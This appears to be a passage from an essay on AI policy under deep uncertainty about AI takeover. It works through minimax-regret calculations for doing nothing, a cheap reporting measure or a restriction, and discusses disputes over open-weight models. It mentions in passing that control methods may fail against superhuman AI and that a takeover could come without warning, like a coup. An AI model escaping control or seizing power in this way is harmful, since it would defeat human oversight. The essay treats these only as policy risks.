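This is good evidence that a policy can appeal to people with very different forecasts. The agreement includes some measures aimed directly at takeover, such as limits on the power that AI systems hold. But the authors agreed on the direction of policy much more than on its strength. They all wanted auditors to examine the most advanced models, but they didn't say how long a company should have to wait for the auditors, or whether a bad result should stop a release. They also disagreed about how far control can replace alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think methods of control other than alignment will help manage AI's effects, while *AI 2027* predicts that those methods will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

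Others have recommended similar preparation. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of a competitive national AI strategy. *Radical Optionality* argues for building government capacity early, because this takes years and a society that waits until AI transforms the world will start too late.

Agreement on a policy hasn't always led to action. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that they had yet to see concrete US federal action even on transparency, audits and protection for safety research. They blame this partly on how many people have to cooperate. Resilience needs laws, money and work by many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. A disputed policy may therefore take effect before an agreed one.

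### Measuring regret

The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting where two members of the US Congress and outside experts discussed "no-regrets" actions to prepare for advanced AI. In decision theory, the *regret* of a policy at a given level of risk is how much worse its expected result is than that of the best available policy at that level. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1951 that someone without probabilities could choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

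Suppose again that a takeover would be a loss of 100, and that a government has three options. It can do nothing. It can take a cheap measure, such as requiring companies to report incidents, which costs 0.2 and cuts the risk by 10%. Or it can impose a restriction that costs 5 and cuts the risk by 60%. At a risk of 25%, doing nothing has an expected loss of 25. The cheap measure has one of 0.2 + 22.5, or 22.7, and the restriction one of 5 + 10, or 15. The restriction is best, so doing nothing has a regret of 10 and the cheap measure a regret of 7.7. The government can work out the regrets at other levels of risk in the same way:

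| | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 5% | Risk of 25% | Largest regret | Largest regret without the 25% case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.3 | 10 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Cheap measure | 0.19 | 0 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 0.19 |
| Restriction | 4.94 | 2.3 | 0 | 4.94 | 4.94 |

If the government considers all three levels of risk, it will minimise its largest regret by choosing the restriction. If it leaves out the 25% case, it will choose the cheap measure. The government doesn't have to say how likely each level is, but it still makes a judgment about the risk when it decides whether to include 25%.

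The choice depends mostly on the highest figure on the list. If the lowest figure is 0.1%, the government will choose the cheap measure when the highest is 19% and the restriction when it is 20%. Raising the lowest figure to 1% would move the point where the choice switches only to about 18%. So officials who hoped to avoid arguing about whether the risk is 8% or 12% may end up arguing about whether it could possibly be 20%.

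The method also gives every figure on the list the same importance. Suppose the government's advisers would, if pressed, give 0.1% a 90% chance of being right, 5% a 9% chance and 25% a 1% chance. Their average is about 0.8%. The cheap measure is worth its cost only above 2%, so they would expect to do best by doing nothing. Someone who minimises the largest regret will still choose the restriction because of the 25% figure, which the advisers consider very unlikely to be right. This is no objection if the advisers have no idea how to weigh the figures, but most people have some idea, and it is wasteful to ignore it.

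A stranger problem is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose an official proposes to subsidise faster AI development, which would bring benefits worth 6 but raise the risk by 40%. If the risk is 0.1%, the subsidy is by far the best option, so the restriction's regret at that risk rises from 4.94 to 10.9. The cheap measure's largest regret is still 7.7 and the subsidy's is 14, so the government now picks the cheap measure over the restriction, although it has learned nothing new about either.

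Regret is more useful for showing where a plan is weak. The cheap measure is weak in the 25% case, so the government could take it now and impose the restriction later if there are signs that the risk is high. Suppose those signs would appear if the risk were 25% but not otherwise, and that the two measures together would then cut the risk by 50%, because it would be too late to prevent some of the danger. The expected loss in the 25% case would be 0.2 + 5 + 12.5, or 17.7. The plan's largest regret would be 2.7, which is less than that of any of the three original options.

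This depends on getting a warning in time. If the measures came so late that they cut the risk by only 30%, the plan's largest regret would be 7.7, no better than the cheap measure alone. The measures would have to cut the risk by at least 41% to beat an immediate restriction. If an AI takeover resembles a coup, the warning may never come. So anyone who recommends waiting for evidence should also support the tests and reporting rules that could provide it.

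### Whether people can agree on a range

People who favour robust policies can reply that it is much easier to agree on a range than on a number. People can include a figure in the range without believing it, as long as they accept that a reasonable person could. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic ended at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%. Even if they never agreed on a single figure, both could accept that a government should consider everything from 0.1% to 20%.

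This reply works well for measures with small downsides. If the risk of takeover were the sceptic's 0.12%, the measure with a downside of 0.2 units would produce a net loss of about 0.19. At 20%, it would produce a net gain of 1.8. The sceptic loses so little that he may agree to keep the peace, or because he thinks he might be wrong. But the restriction would produce a net loss of about 4.9 units by the sceptic's figure and a net gain of 7 by the concerned participant's. Once the sceptic sees that putting 20% on the list will lead to the restriction, he has a strong motive to argue that no reasonable person could believe 20%, and the two are again arguing about the probability.

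They could try to agree on how to choose the range, such as by using the middle half of a panel's estimates, before anyone knows which policy it will lead to. Among the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. If those were estimates of takeover, a government that minimised its largest regret over that range would choose the cheap measure. The middle half of the superforecasters' estimates ran from almost zero to 1%, and on that range the government would do nothing. The disagreement would then be about who should sit on the panel. This is still some progress, because the public can see who is on a panel and object, but can't see why an official felt that 25% was or wasn't worth considering.

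In the comments on *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, the post's author accepted a reader's objection that the choice of scenarios can be arbitrary. The author thought that focusing on wildly unrealistic worst cases would do more harm than good, and that there are methods for choosing better scenarios, though these still involve judgment. Choosing a probability also involves judgment, but with a range, a rough judgment is often enough. For a measure that costs almost nothing, it makes little difference whether the top of the range is 15% or 40%.

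### The policies that stay in dispute

A range of probabilities is least helpful when people disagree about what a policy would do. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose most attempts to stop powerful AI from spreading, such as licences for building it or bans on open-weight models. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no similar bottleneck, and that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They consider American controls on chip exports a modest step that can't keep dangerous abilities out of reach for long. They think a government would need more and more power over what people may build and publish to keep those abilities out of reach.

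They also think such restrictions could increase the danger. If everyone relied on a few models, one flaw could affect them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if governments counted on keeping AI scarce, they might neglect other defences and be unprepared if a cheaper training method made it common.

To Narayanan and Kapoor, then, the claim that the restriction would cut the risk by 60% is as doubtful as any p(doom). Suppose the restriction has a 50% chance of cutting the risk by 60% and a 50% chance of raising it by 20%. On average it would cut the risk by only 20%, so at a cost of 5 it would be better than doing nothing only if the risk were above 25%, compared with about 8% when its effect was certain. Two people who agree that the risk is 15% could therefore still disagree about the restriction.

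Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about scarcity is strongest when the risk is misuse, because people who misuse AI need only a model that is good enough for their purpose. It may be weaker when the risk is takeover. If only the most capable systems could take control, delaying their spread by a few months could matter, provided somebody used the time to test them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that giving defenders early access to new abilities can help.

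Open-weight models are the hardest case, because both allowing and banning them could be difficult to reverse. A government can't recall the copies of a dangerous model after its release. It can lift a ban on open models later, but by then a handful of companies may be powerful enough to resist competition. People who mainly fear takeover will usually think it worse to release a dangerous model than to ban a harmless one, and people who mainly fear concentrated power will usually think the opposite. Both groups could still agree to test each model before its release and to allow those that add little to what people can already download. They would still disagree about the most capable models, and there a government has to decide which mistake it would rather risk.
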